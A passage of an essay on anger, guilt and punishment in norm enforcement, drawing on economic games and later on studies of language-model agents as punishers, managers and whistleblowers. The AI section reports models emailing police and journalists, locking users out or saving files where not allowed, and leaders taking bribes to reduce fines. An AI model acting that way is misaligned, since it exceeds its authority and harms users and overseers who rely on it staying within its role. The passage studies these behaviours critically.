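These answers fit the theory, but a dislike of inequality could produce the same pattern of punishment. The free rider is the richest player in the group, and spending 5 tokens to take 15 from him narrows the gap between him and the punisher from 20 tokens to 10. Critics who reanalysed the 2002 data concluded that a wish for equality mattered more than a wish to punish free riding. But a wish for equality can't explain all the punishment, because the bystanders who punished two mutual defectors had 40 units each while the defectors had only 25, so punishing them widened the gap.

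A better test is to change how angry people are while keeping the money at stake the same. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment*, cite several experiments in which people punished more after researchers had made them angry. They also cite Seip and colleagues, who found that people punished because unfairness made them angry, not merely because they noticed it. This is fairly good evidence that anger is a cause of punishment, but it doesn't show that anger is good for a group. In one public goods experiment, players in an angry mood punished more harshly than players in a happy mood, but they also contributed less, and their groups earned less.

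In 2021, Joseph Heffner, Jae-Young Son and Oriel FeldmanHall asked responders in the ultimatum game to predict, before seeing an offer, both the amount and how they would feel about it. Suppose a responder expects £4 and mild pleasure, but gets £1 and feels awful. Her prediction error for money is −3, calculated as r − V was in the card game, and she has a second prediction error for the difference between how she feels and how she expected to feel. Across four studies with about a thousand people, the errors about feelings predicted punishment more strongly than the errors about money. So feelings seem to help predict a person's choice in a way that payoffs alone don't, though the feeling need not be anger.

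The emotion that leads people to enforce norms may often be quieter than anger. Heffner and FeldmanHall (2022), in *A probabilistic map of emotional experiences during competitive social interactions*, suspected that researchers found anger because they asked about anger. They had 1,491 people place 20 emotion words on a grid, with unpleasant to pleasant along one side and calm to intense along the other. The participants then played one of three games and marked their feelings on the same grid, without naming them. A neural network estimated which word best fitted each mark. When players rejected an offer, the network gave sadness a probability of 13.5 per cent, disappointment 12.8, disgust 12.5 and anger 10.3. Anger came first only for the worst offers, 5 cents out of a dollar, and even then it was about level with sadness and disgust.

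The differences are small, and the method is not very good at telling emotions apart. In a test on marks with known labels, the network picked the right word 36 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. The grid also leaves out the difference between wanting to confront someone and wanting to get away from them, which is a large part of how anger differs from disgust. Some people put "angry" in the middle of the intensity scale. Rejecting an offer is also an unusual kind of punishment, because a disappointed person might do it just to be finished with the proposer. Still, the results make it unlikely that people need to be furious before they will pay to punish, and calm displeasure seems to be enough for many of them.

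People may also punish because they want the wrongdoer to know what they think of him. Philippsen and colleagues describe an ultimatum game by Xiao and Houser in which responders rejected fewer unfair offers if they could send the proposer a message. In another experiment, by Dickinson and Masclet, writing a message reduced punishment even though the players knew nobody would receive it, which suggests that they were venting their anger. Philippsen and colleagues tested both explanations with 1,681 people, who played the prisoner's dilemma and could pay to punish their partners. Some sent their partner an emoji after each round, some recorded one privately, and the rest did neither. Sending an emoji slightly reduced people's punishment of partners who had exploited them. Recording one privately did not, and it made people cooperate less.

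So a clear statement of disapproval can replace a little of the punishment, but most people still want the cheat to lose something. After a partner defected, players chose the neutral emoji most often (25 per cent) and the angry one second (20 per cent). The stakes were only a few cents, though, and a tenant who has lost £900 would probably choose differently.

### How people avoid punishing alone

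Someone who punishes alone bears the whole burden and may also become unpopular. She can avoid this by waiting until she knows that others disapprove too, but knowing this could also make her less likely to act. If the neighbour hears that the whole street is angry with the landlord, she may feel safer about testifying, or she may decide that somebody else will do it.

*Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* (Konishi, Oe and colleagues, 2017) proposes that moral emotions prevent the second reaction. If other people's disapproval makes the neighbour angrier, she will be less inclined to work out whether she can stay at home. Many neighbours will then become willing to act at about the same time, and each will bear a smaller share of the burden.

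In their first study, 237 Japanese students read about offences with no obvious victim, such as downloading pirated films or wearing everyday clothes to a wedding. The more widely participants thought others would condemn an act, the more outrage they felt. Outraged people might simply assume that everyone agrees with them, so the researchers told 102 other students either that most earlier participants had found an act "extremely bad" or that most had found it "not terribly bad". The students who heard that others condemned the act felt more outrage and were more willing to fine the offender. Both effects were small, and hearing that others condemned the act did not make students less willing to tell the offender that he had dropped his wallet.

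Konishi and colleagues then asked 687 people about a real offence they had witnessed. People again felt more outrage the more condemnation they expected from others, and those who felt more outrage were more likely to have intervened. Many had done something easy, such as calling the police. On average, those who intervened said restoring fairness had mattered more to them than punishing the offender.

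This mechanism would unite a street against an honest landlord as well as it does against a dishonest one. The students grew more outraged because of what an experimenter told them about other people's opinions, so a false rumour could have the same effect. Konishi and colleagues' theory also depends on punishers worrying about their reputation, and the evidence on that is mixed. They cite research in which lone punishers seemed less likeable, while FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner (2018), in *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action*, cite research in which people trusted punishers more.

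### Revenge and bad norms

People do not reliably direct their anger at those who deserve it. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported on public goods games in 16 cities. Players everywhere punished free riders, but in some cities they also paid to punish people who contributed more than they did. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, players from Saudi Arabia, Greece and Oman punished generous contributors about as readily as free riders. By the tenth round, players in Athens and Riyadh were contributing about a third of their tokens. Players in Boston earned more than two and a half times as much as players in Muscat.

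Revenge probably explains part of this. The players who had received the most punishment were the most likely to punish contributors. They couldn't see who had punished them, but they could guess it was someone who had contributed a lot. Herrmann and colleagues also found more of this behaviour in societies where people had less faith in the law. That is only a correlation across 16 cities, and the causation could run either way, since people who expect revenge from their neighbours have less reason to rely on rules.

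Punishment works even worse when its targets can retaliate. In another 2008 experiment, Nikos Nikiforakis let players see who had punished them and strike back. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Contributors became reluctant to punish, cooperation collapsed, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish. This is a small version of a feud, in which each side sees its own attack as a just response to the last one. Guilt keeps some people from taking revenge, but it doesn't restrain a free rider who thinks the punishment was unfair.

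Anger also enforces whatever norms a group has. Elster points out that in societies with strong norms of revenge, people may shun a man who fails to avenge an insult, and that racists have shunned people for befriending members of a minority. So feeling indignant when someone breaks a norm doesn't show whether the norm is good.

### Outside the laboratory

According to the theory of strong reciprocity, people cooperate as much as they do because some of them both cooperate and punish those who don't (Eriksson, 2017, *Informal punishment of non-cooperators*). The philosopher Francesco Guala challenged the evidence for this in 2012. He accepted that people in laboratories give up money to punish others, but he found few comparable sacrifices in anthropologists' accounts of small societies. People there mostly gossip, mock offenders or avoid them, which requires little sacrifice, and they tend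 to act together against a serious offender. Laboratory players sit alone at screens and can punish only by taking money from someone, and the experimenter protects them from retaliation.

Researchers have since looked for costly punishment in public places. Loukas Balafoutas and Nikiforakis had actors break minor rules in front of passengers in the main underground station in Athens. Some passengers confronted them, but most did not. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis later ran similar experiments in Germany with Bettina Rockenbach, where strangers could also punish offenders indirectly by withholding help. When people had that option, they confronted offenders less often. In a further study, people did not punish worse offences more, although in the laboratory punishment rises steadily with the severity of the offence. People were more afraid that a serious offender would retaliate.

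That last result suggests that anger alone may not protect a community. Bystanders might scold someone for dropping a coffee cup but keep quiet when he dumps a lorry-load of rubbish. Guala's criticism doesn't rule out harsh punishment in real communities, though. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd found that among the Turkana, herders in Kenya, men who behaved like cowards or deserted during cattle raids could face beatings and fines. The community usually discussed the case first, and men of the offender's own age carried out the penalty, so individuals were not simply acting on their own anger.

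### Making enforcement a job

Many communities have given the work of enforcement to particular people. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of how villages manage shared pastures, forests and water. In the Swiss village of Törbel, villagers could not send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, so he had a financial reason to enforce it and didn't need to be angry at them.

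Ostrom found that long-lasting systems usually have graduated sanctions, which start very low and rise if the offender persists or does serious harm. The first penalty may be little more than a reminder. From it, the offender learns that somebody is watching, and everyone else learns that they are not fools for obeying. A small first penalty also does little damage if the accused had an emergency or was innocent. Anger, by contrast, is often strongest when people first discover that someone has cheated them.

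A shared fund can also deal with the second-order free-rider problem. In 2012 Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski let players choose between punishing free riders themselves and paying in advance for a fund to do it. Players preferred the fund if it also penalised those who contributed to the common pot but not to the fund. Before an offence happens, it is much easier to identify people who refuse to pay for a fund than people who would keep quiet about a cheat. A group of four would also gain by hiring a reliable inspector for any fee below 48 tokens, because together they earn 128 tokens if everyone contributes fully and 80 if nobody contributes.

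These arrangements are functional substitutes for anger that people built long before computers. They give enforcers a reason to act other than anger, and they set a fixed scale of penalties. The function of anger can therefore be separated from the feeling, at least in the enforcer.

A penalty without disapproval can fail, however. Elster describes a trust game in which the investor, who sends the money, told the trustee how much to return and could threaten a fine for returning less. Trustees returned the least when the investor threatened the fine, and the most when he could have threatened it but didn't. They may have taken the threat as an insult, and a general law is less personal. But something similar happened when nurseries in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that lateness increased, and that it stayed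 high after the nurseries dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. The fine was also small, and a larger one might well have worked.

Most institutions also need ordinary people to bring them cases. In England, a landlord who fails to place a deposit in an approved protection scheme can owe the tenant between one and three times its value, up to £2,700 for a £900 deposit. A judge doesn't have to be angry to apply this penalty, but the tenant normally has to bring the claim herself. The money gives her a reason to do so even if she isn't angry, so the penalty partly substitutes for resentment as well as deterring landlords. A neighbour who testifies gets no money for it, so the court still depends on the neighbour's indignation or sense of duty, as the police do when they need a witness to call them.

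Levy (2022), in *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment*, argues that institutions also have a duty to respond to the public's anger. When people hand the power to punish over to the group, he says, the group must punish offenders even where this deters nobody, because otherwise a basic human drive goes unsatisfied. He cites research in which people say they want punishment to prevent crime, but choose sentences according to what the offender deserves. Levy's argument explains why a government that never punished might lose support. It doesn't show that every offender has to suffer, since many victims might settle for compensation and a public finding that they were wronged. How many would is an empirical question, though the emoji experiments suggest that words alone would not satisfy most of them.

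Indignation is hardest to replace when the enforcers do wrong. Törbel's official earned more if he fined more people, so he had a reason to miscount an honest farmer's cows. The village could appoint someone to inspect his work, but the inspector might accept a share of the fines to keep quiet. The system eventually depends on farmers who are not paid to check anything but are indignant enough to protest when a neighbour is fined for a cow he doesn't own.

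## How AI agents punish and report wrongdoing

An AI agent can fine a cheat or report a fraud whether or not it has anything like anger. Doing this well is harder, because the agent must identify the right person, choose a penalty that fits the offence, allow for the downsides of punishing and the chance of a mistake, and act only where it has the authority. Anger motivates people to punish, but it doesn't ensure that they do any of this, as the players who paid to punish generous contributors showed.

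### Models as bystanders

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 adults in a version of the third-party punishment game. In each round, one player divided 30 points with another, in splits from 15:15 to 20:10 in the divider's favor. A bystander with 10 points could give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Each of the six splits was paired with each of the ten possible sacrifices, making 60 rounds.

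The 4,068 agents came from four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1), each playing 1,017 characters. The researchers gave each character the age, gender and personality scores of one human participant, including a score for how strongly that person reacts to injustice.

People punished more often as the split became more unequal, and less often as the price of punishing rose. The models punished much more often at 16:14 than at 15:15, but about as often for a two-point gap as for a ten-point one. The price had less effect on them, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more. Overall, the odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1.

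The game's design explains some of this. A bystander couldn't take two points from someone who had kept 16. She had to take all 16 or nothing, so a person who thought the split slightly unfair could express that only by punishing some of the time. The models were clearly poor at judging whether a small offence deserved a large penalty, but they couldn't choose a small one. The number of points they had to give up to punish also had little effect on them, which is less surprising than it looks because their points couldn't buy them anything. People received real money, though only about a penny a round.

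The 2026 paper *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* also reports an all-or-none pattern. Participants could give money to someone who had relied on group statistics to judge people, or to someone who had treated the groups as equal. The median human gift was 0 cents to the first and 15 cents to the second, but individuals varied. Claude gave those same amounts in every trial, while GPT-4o gave 15 cents almost regardless of who the recipient was.

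### What a reported feeling can show

Liu's bystanders also rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, on scales from −100 to 100, before and after each choice. All four models reported stronger displeasure at unfair splits than people did. For three of them, the ratings also correlated more strongly with punishment than people's ratings did. The correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with −0.19 for people.

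The researchers then removed the questions about feelings and ran the game again. Bystanders punished less without the questions, and the difference was larger in every model except o3-mini than in people. People who solved sums on the same kind of grid did not punish more, so the extra step alone doesn't explain the human result.

The evidence does not establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the models use emotion-like states to guide decisions. A model writes one token at a time, and everything it has written affects what comes next. Once it has written "−80", punishing fits the text better than accepting, even if nothing inside the model corresponded to −80 beforehand. A judgment that the split was unequal could also have produced both the rating and the penalty. And asking about feelings implies that they ought to matter.

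A better test would measure the model's emotion vectors before it writes a rating, then alter them and check whether the rating and the penalty both change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, did something similar for generosity in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. They identified internal features that differed between a generous and a selfish player in the dictator game, and swapped their activity. Changing features linked to strategy, with words such as "equal" and "zero", shifted the gifts substantially, while changing those linked to sentiment, such as "hate" and "sad", had very little effect. Pushing the model in the generous direction also made it hold out for better offers as a responder in the ultimatum game. In this model, insisting on a fair share therefore seems to depend more on a representation of fair division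 than on sentiment. But they didn't test anger at a cheat, and larger models may work differently.

Regardless, Liu's experiment suggests that asking an AI judge how it feels about a party before it rules may make it harsher. All four models tested are now obsolete, so developers would need to check for this effect in the model they plan to use.

### Models that preferred rewards

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found what looks like the opposite in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could punish and reward each other or one whose members could not. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pot, which worked as in the standard game. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to take three from another agent or to give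 another agent one.

The table compares the models with people in an earlier experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues. A free rider here is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | almost none by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
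| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The five lower rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They mostly cooperated less. o1-mini often joined the group without sanctions, explained that free riding there would maximise its own payoff, and gradually reduced its contributions towards zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept its contributions near 10 tokens whatever the others did. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort are weak evidence because each comes from a single run.

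People punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the reverse. Rewarding is less wasteful, because a reward only moves a token from one player to another, while a punishment destroys four. But a group that relies on rewards has to keep paying everyone who behaves well, and can do little about someone who would rather free ride than earn the reward. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether the models understood deterrence at all.

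### Why the results seem to disagree

Both studies tested DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3 punished unequal splits almost automatically as a bystander, but as a group member it punished only about once for every twenty rewards it gave.

The simplest explanation for the DeepSeek-V3 agents' low rate of punishment is that they had few offenders to punish, since none of them contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The agents also had different options. Liu's bystanders could only punish or do nothing, while group members could also reward behavior they valued. The bystanders had just written down how they felt, often while playing a character with a high score for sensitivity to injustice. They would never meet the divider again, whereas group members kept playing together and had some reason to avoid a feud.

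These differences are enough to reconcile the results. The two tendencies can also occur in the same model, since o3-mini was quick to punish others' unfairness and contributed only moderately itself.

Both studies have a more basic weakness. *In Search of Machine Normativity*, a 2026 review, points out that the experimenter sets the payoffs in such games, and the payoffs largely determine the outcome. A model is also likely to recognise a prompt that begins by announcing a public goods game, so it may copy the player behaviour described in its training texts.

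### Newer models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's cooperation was better predicted by which company made it than by its reasoning ability, so the claim that reasoning makes models selfish is too simple.

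Many of these models retaliate firmly. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner defected. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 84 and 0.3 per cent of the time. Llama-3.3-70B, the most generous model in the table above, cooperated more often after its partner defected (22 per cent) than after its partner cooperated (14 per cent). A model's conduct in one game is evidently a poor guide to its conduct in another. Affonso ran the newest models only once in each condition, so their individual figures are rough.

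Newer models seem to retaliate mainly in response to what their partner does. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners with computer-generated faces. Older models cooperated 55 per cent of the time with partners whose expressions suggested a wish to cooperate, and 44 per cent with partners who seemed pleased to exploit them. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 relied more on the partner's moves and reputation, and expressions affected them less consistently. An AI enforcer that ignores facial expressions is harder to manipulate with them, but it might also miss real remorse.

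Costly punishment often lowers contributions to the common pool in small models. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the four-player public goods game with twelve such models. In four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, the option to punish lowered contributions in the last round, by as much as half of what the players had. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment (a rank correlation of −0.84). Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change. The order in which options are listed can also affect these models' behaviour. Reversing the two moves in a prisoner's dilemma reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

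Punishment may also do little to change some models' behavior, because they hardly adjust to what happens in a game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found that contributions by models from the Qwen 2.5 family stayed flat or rose over the rounds, while people's fell. The models didn't start free riding even in a round they were told was the last. Teo concludes that they pick a level of cooperation to suit the type of game and then stick to it.

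*In Search of Machine Normativity*, by Ilya Horiguchi and colleagues, reports an experiment in which model agents could develop norms against cheating, including a norm of punishing those who failed to punish. In two of ten runs with very bold and vengeful agents, nearly everyone cheated and the group punished whoever objected, apparently because objecting disturbed the peace.

Among people, the hard part of enforcement is finding someone willing to accept the personal losses it can bring. A model with nothing of its own to lose doesn't have this problem. When AI agents punish or report wrongdoing badly, the cause is usually poor judgment or too little restraint, and more anger would not fix either.

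### Giving one agent the power to punish

Human communities often appoint an official to punish wrongdoers, and researchers have tried this with models. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) made one of five agents a manager that could see every contribution and hand out punishments and rewards. Grok 3 contributed something in 16 per cent of turns without a manager and in every turn with one. Qwen Plus never contributed without a manager and did so in 56 to 76 per cent of turns with one, but it still broke many of its promises.

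The manager probably had a smaller effect than this suggests, because the groups with managers could also talk and the comparison groups could not. In a separate experiment without managers, letting the agents talk raised Grok's rate from 4.5 to 95 per cent and Qwen's to 62 per cent. Seyedin and colleagues ran only five trials per condition and counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so differences of a few points mean little.

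They also paid some managers a salary. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents, which had made no private deals before, then began offering favours in return for votes.

Bribery tests an enforcer's integrity more directly. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reports 4,320 games in which members could send money to the leader who set their fines. A leader could accept a payment and still fine the member who made it, but leaders using GPT-5.6 Luna usually gave smaller fines to members who paid. Leaders told only to maximise their own earnings fined free riders 7.7 points on average if they offered nothing and 1.8 if they offered a payment. Leaders told to put the group's earnings first fined less overall but still favoured free riders who paid, fining them 0.7 points compared with 2.3 for those who didn't.

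With Claude Haiku 5.5, members hardly ever offered bribes, but leaders who weren't instructed to help the group fined more heavily under the new arrangement, even though contributions fell. Nobody receives the fines in this game, so each point fined reduces the group's total. Group earnings fell by 11.5 per cent.

Publishing everyone's contributions, offers and fines didn't reliably help. Baltaji and Varshney added a scripted player who contributed nothing and offered the leader one point each round. Earnings in Luna's groups fell by 15 to 19 per cent without a public record and by 20 to 26 per cent with one. Other members may have learned from the record that bribing the leader took fewer points than contributing. They had no way to remove the leader, even when they could see the corruption.

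These leaders took bribes because they were instructed to maximise their earnings. An AI inspector in the Swiss village of Törbel would not want money for itself, and its makers could refuse to let it receive any. They would still have to make sure it doesn't value something else a farmer could offer, such as a good rating.

### Reporting wrongdoing without being asked

The neighbour who saw the old carpet stain could not fine the landlord, but she could tell the court. AI models also sometimes report wrongdoing without being asked. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes did this in tests. When the scenario involved serious wrongdoing, and the model had suitable tools and an instruction to take initiative, it might lock users out of a system or email journalists and the police.

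*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes WhistleBench, a set of tests that Agrawal and colleagues built to measure how likely models are to whistleblow. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) counts attempts to send information outside the conversation without the user's instruction or approval, to recipients such as a company's own compliance team, a regulator or a newspaper. It also counts saving incriminating letters somewhere the model isn't supposed to use.

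This resembles indignation, because the agent responds to a wrong done to someone else and tries to get something done about it. The resemblance may be shallow, since a model trained on many stories about employees who expose fraud may just be imitating those stories.

There is a good case for letting machines report wrongdoing, because software can often detect what users and regulators can't. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of pop-ups that ask for consent to collect data. Earlier researchers found that some websites collect the data even when users haven't agreed, and a program inside the system could detect this.

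There are also good reasons for caution, since a model may misread an innocent document or be misled by a false one that a rival has planted. The same model may also read the files of thousands of people and repeat its mistake in each similar case, whereas a mistaken neighbour causes trouble for one landlord. Reporting on users is particularly fraught. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a smart house that detects marijuana in a teenager's room and calls the police, and they argue for very strong privacy at home.

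Their proposal therefore covers only reports about the organisation that makes or deploys the system. A report gets protection as whistleblowing if the agent had privileged access to the information, makes a serious and coherent allegation that reliable evidence doesn't contradict, and uses an authorised channel. The first channel is the company's internal compliance office. If that fails, or the matter is urgent, the report can go to an independent auditor or a regulator, but not to a newspaper. The institution hides the reporter's identity behind a pseudonym and screens out false reports.

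These rules would replace a human whistleblower's judgment about where and when to report. The first step is the weakest, because a company that is breaking the law may also control its compliance office. An agent needs some way to tell that the office has suppressed its report, and a simple way would be to set a deadline for a reply.

Models need such rules because they seem to lack people's sense of when a matter is none of their business. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that models predict observers of a broken norm will be more punitive and readier to intervene than people predict. People hold back if they barely know the offender, if the offence is minor or if someone else has a better claim to object. The models also left out the shame and guilt people may feel when a relative misbehaves, which can lead them to speak to the relative privately or make amends to the victim.

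The public may accept machines that enforce fairness within a defined role. According to *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people didn't object to a model that enforced fairness when responding to offers on someone's behalf in the ultimatum game. That acceptance may not extend to an agent that emails the police, because the agent has given itself the role of enforcer, while the rules of the game let a responder reject offers.

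### Penalties when some accusations are false

An explicit schedule of penalties can supply the restraint that models lack. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), for example, describes a system in which a rule-based monitor watches a market of AI agents for collusion and a controller raises the penalties step by step.

Suppose the deposit service oversees 1,000 landlords, each with three tenancies that end over a few years. 900 of the landlords are honest, and the other 100 try to keep the £900 deposit every time. The service catches 80 per cent of these attempts and wrongly finds against honest landlords in 5 per cent of their tenancies. Any landlord it finds against has to return the £900 and pay a fine.

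Even with a 5 per cent error rate, 36 per cent of all findings are wrong, because 900 honest landlords with three tenancies each produce 135 false findings, while the cheats produce 240 true ones. If the fines made every cheat reform, all the remaining findings would be wrong.

An all-or-none punisher might charge £2,700 every time. A graduated schedule might charge £300 for the first finding, £900 for the second and £2,700 for the third. About 13.5 per cent of honest landlords would have one false finding, 0.7 per cent would have two, and roughly one in 8,000 would have three. The average honest landlord would therefore pay

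0.1354 × £300 + 0.0071 × £1,200 + 0.000125 × £3,900 ≈ £50.

| Fine | Average honest landlord pays | All honest landlords pay | Average persistent cheat pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2,700 every time | £405 | £364,500 | £6,480 |
| £300, then £900, then £2,700 | £50 | about £44,700 | £2,486 |
| £300 every time | £45 | £40,500 | £720 |

The graduated schedule removes almost 90 per cent of the wrongful fines and still makes cheating unprofitable from the start. A cheat has a 20 per cent chance of keeping £900, an expected gain of £180, and an 80 per cent chance of a £300 fine, an expected loss of £240. If the first penalty were only a warning, everyone could safely cheat until the first time they were caught.

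A flat £300 fine harms honest landlords slightly less than the graduated schedule does, and it deters the ordinary cheat, but not a more careful one. If the service catches him only half the time, he expects to gain £450 per tenancy and lose £150, so he carries on. Under the graduated schedule, his fine rises to £2,700 after two findings, which makes his expected fine £1,350. That protection costs the average honest landlord about £5.

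The fines should also rise with the amount withheld. Otherwise, a landlord who overcharges by £20 pays as much as one who keeps the whole deposit, and the service repeats the models' mistake with the 16:14 split. A £60 inspection that can still settle the facts is worth ordering even before a first fine, because a 36 per cent chance of wrongly taking £300 is an expected loss of £108.

The arithmetic assumes that one false finding doesn't make another more likely, but with a model it probably does. If the service misreads one landlord's unusual inventory form, it will probably misread the same form at his next two tenancies, and he could owe £3,900 in fines because of a single fault. Before the service imposes a second or third fine, someone should check the case another way, such as by inspecting the carpet in person.

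## How anger and guilt make threats and promises credible

Fines deter a landlord only if he expects someone to collect them even when collecting costs more than the fine brings in. Similarly, a person who makes a promise may later do better by breaking it. These are commitment problems, in which someone would gain by being bound to a threat or promise that will later be against their interest to keep. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed them in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) illustrates his idea with a general who burns the bridges behind his own army. His troops can no longer retreat, so the enemy may decide to retreat instead.

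An army can make its threat to fight credible by burning the bridge behind it, but most people have no such way to stop themselves from backing out. The economists Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank, in *Passions within Reason* (1988), proposed that emotions can bind people instead. If others know that a woman gets angry enough to retaliate even at a loss to herself, they will hesitate to exploit her. They can trust her with their money if they know that guilt would stop her from cheating.

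### A threat with and without anger

Suppose a landlord is considering keeping £200 of a departing tenant's deposit for cleaning she has already done, and she threatens to sue. She would win back the £200, but the case would cost her £250 in time and fees, and cost him £150. The table compares each outcome with what they would have if he returned the money.

| Outcome | Landlord | Calm tenant | Angry tenant |
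|---|---|---|---|
| He returns the £200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He keeps it and she gives up | +£200 | −£200 | −£200 |
| He keeps it and she sues | −£150 | −£250 | −£150 |

The calm tenant loses £50 more by suing than by giving up, so she gives up. The landlord can work this out, so he ignores her threat. The angry tenant values making him pay at an extra £100, so she would sue. A landlord who knows this returns the money, and she never has to go to court. The same would happen if she valued making him pay at any extra amount above £50.

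If the landlord mistakes the angry tenant for a calm one, he keeps the money, she sues, and she ends up £50 poorer than the calm tenant. He returns the money only if he thinks she is more than 57 per cent likely to sue, the probability *p* at which 200(1 − *p*) equals 150*p*. So anger protects her only if he can see it. Stating the threat may also help. *Credible Threats* (2025) proposes a theory in which stated threats change people's beliefs and emotions, and so affect behaviour where standard economic analysis predicts no effect.

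### A promise with and without guilt

Another tenant is deciding whether to renew her lease for a year. The landlord promises to soundproof her bedroom if she stays, but he puts nothing in writing. The work would cost him £200.

| Outcome | Tenant | Landlord |
|---|---|---|
| She moves out | 0 | 0 |
| She renews and he does the work | +£300 | +£400 |
| She renews and he doesn't do the work | −£300 | +£600 |

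Once the tenant has renewed her lease, a landlord who cares only about money will break his promise because doing so saves him £200. She foresees this and moves out, so both miss a deal that would have made them better off.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, add guilt to such calculations. In a two-person case like this one, their model comes to

utility = own payoff − θ × max(0, what the other person expected − what she gets).

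The parameter θ measures how sensitive a person is to guilt. If the tenant is certain he will do the work, she expects £300, and a broken promise leaves her £600 short of that. Breaking the promise is then worth 600 − 600θ to him, and keeping it is worth 400. He keeps it if θ is above 1/3, which is his gain from breaking it (£200) divided by her shortfall (£600).

If she thinks the probability that he will do the work is only τ, she expects 600τ − 300, and a broken promise leaves her 600τ below what she expected. The threshold for θ then rises to 1/(3τ). But she expects to gain from renewing only if τ is above one half. A landlord who understands this can infer from her renewal that τ is at least one half, so a θ of 2/3 is enough to make him keep his word.

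On this model, a landlord has less reason to treat a tenant well if the tenant already expects to be cheated. That may describe guilt accurately, but it would be a bad rule for a public office, because the people who expect least from officials are often those whom officials have treated worst.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg also model a person who dislikes being blamed, rather than one who dislikes letting someone down. In their example, Ann and Bob can each steal $2 from Cleo, who will see only that her money has gone. If θ is between 1 and 2, guilt about letting Cleo down can keep both of them honest. If they mind only her blame, at least one of them will be tempted to steal, because she can't tell who did it.

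### Why people keep promises

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested the effect of promises with a trust game. Player A could end the game with $5 for each player or let player B choose. B could then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 unless it came up 1. If A got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a 1.

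Without messages, 44 per cent of Bs chose to roll, compared with 67 per cent when B could first write to A. Messages from A to B made no significant difference. In a second version of the game, A could end it with each player getting $7. Across both versions, 79 per cent of the Bs who had promised to roll did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who could have promised but hadn't. Part of that gap may exist because Bs who already meant to roll were more willing to promise.

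In the guilt model, B should roll more often if he thinks A expects it. Consistent with this, Bs who rolled gave higher estimates of A's expectations. In the $5 version with messages from B, their average guess was 73 per cent, compared with 45 per cent among those who didn't roll. But a B who has decided to roll may assume that A expected it, in which case the decision explains the guess.

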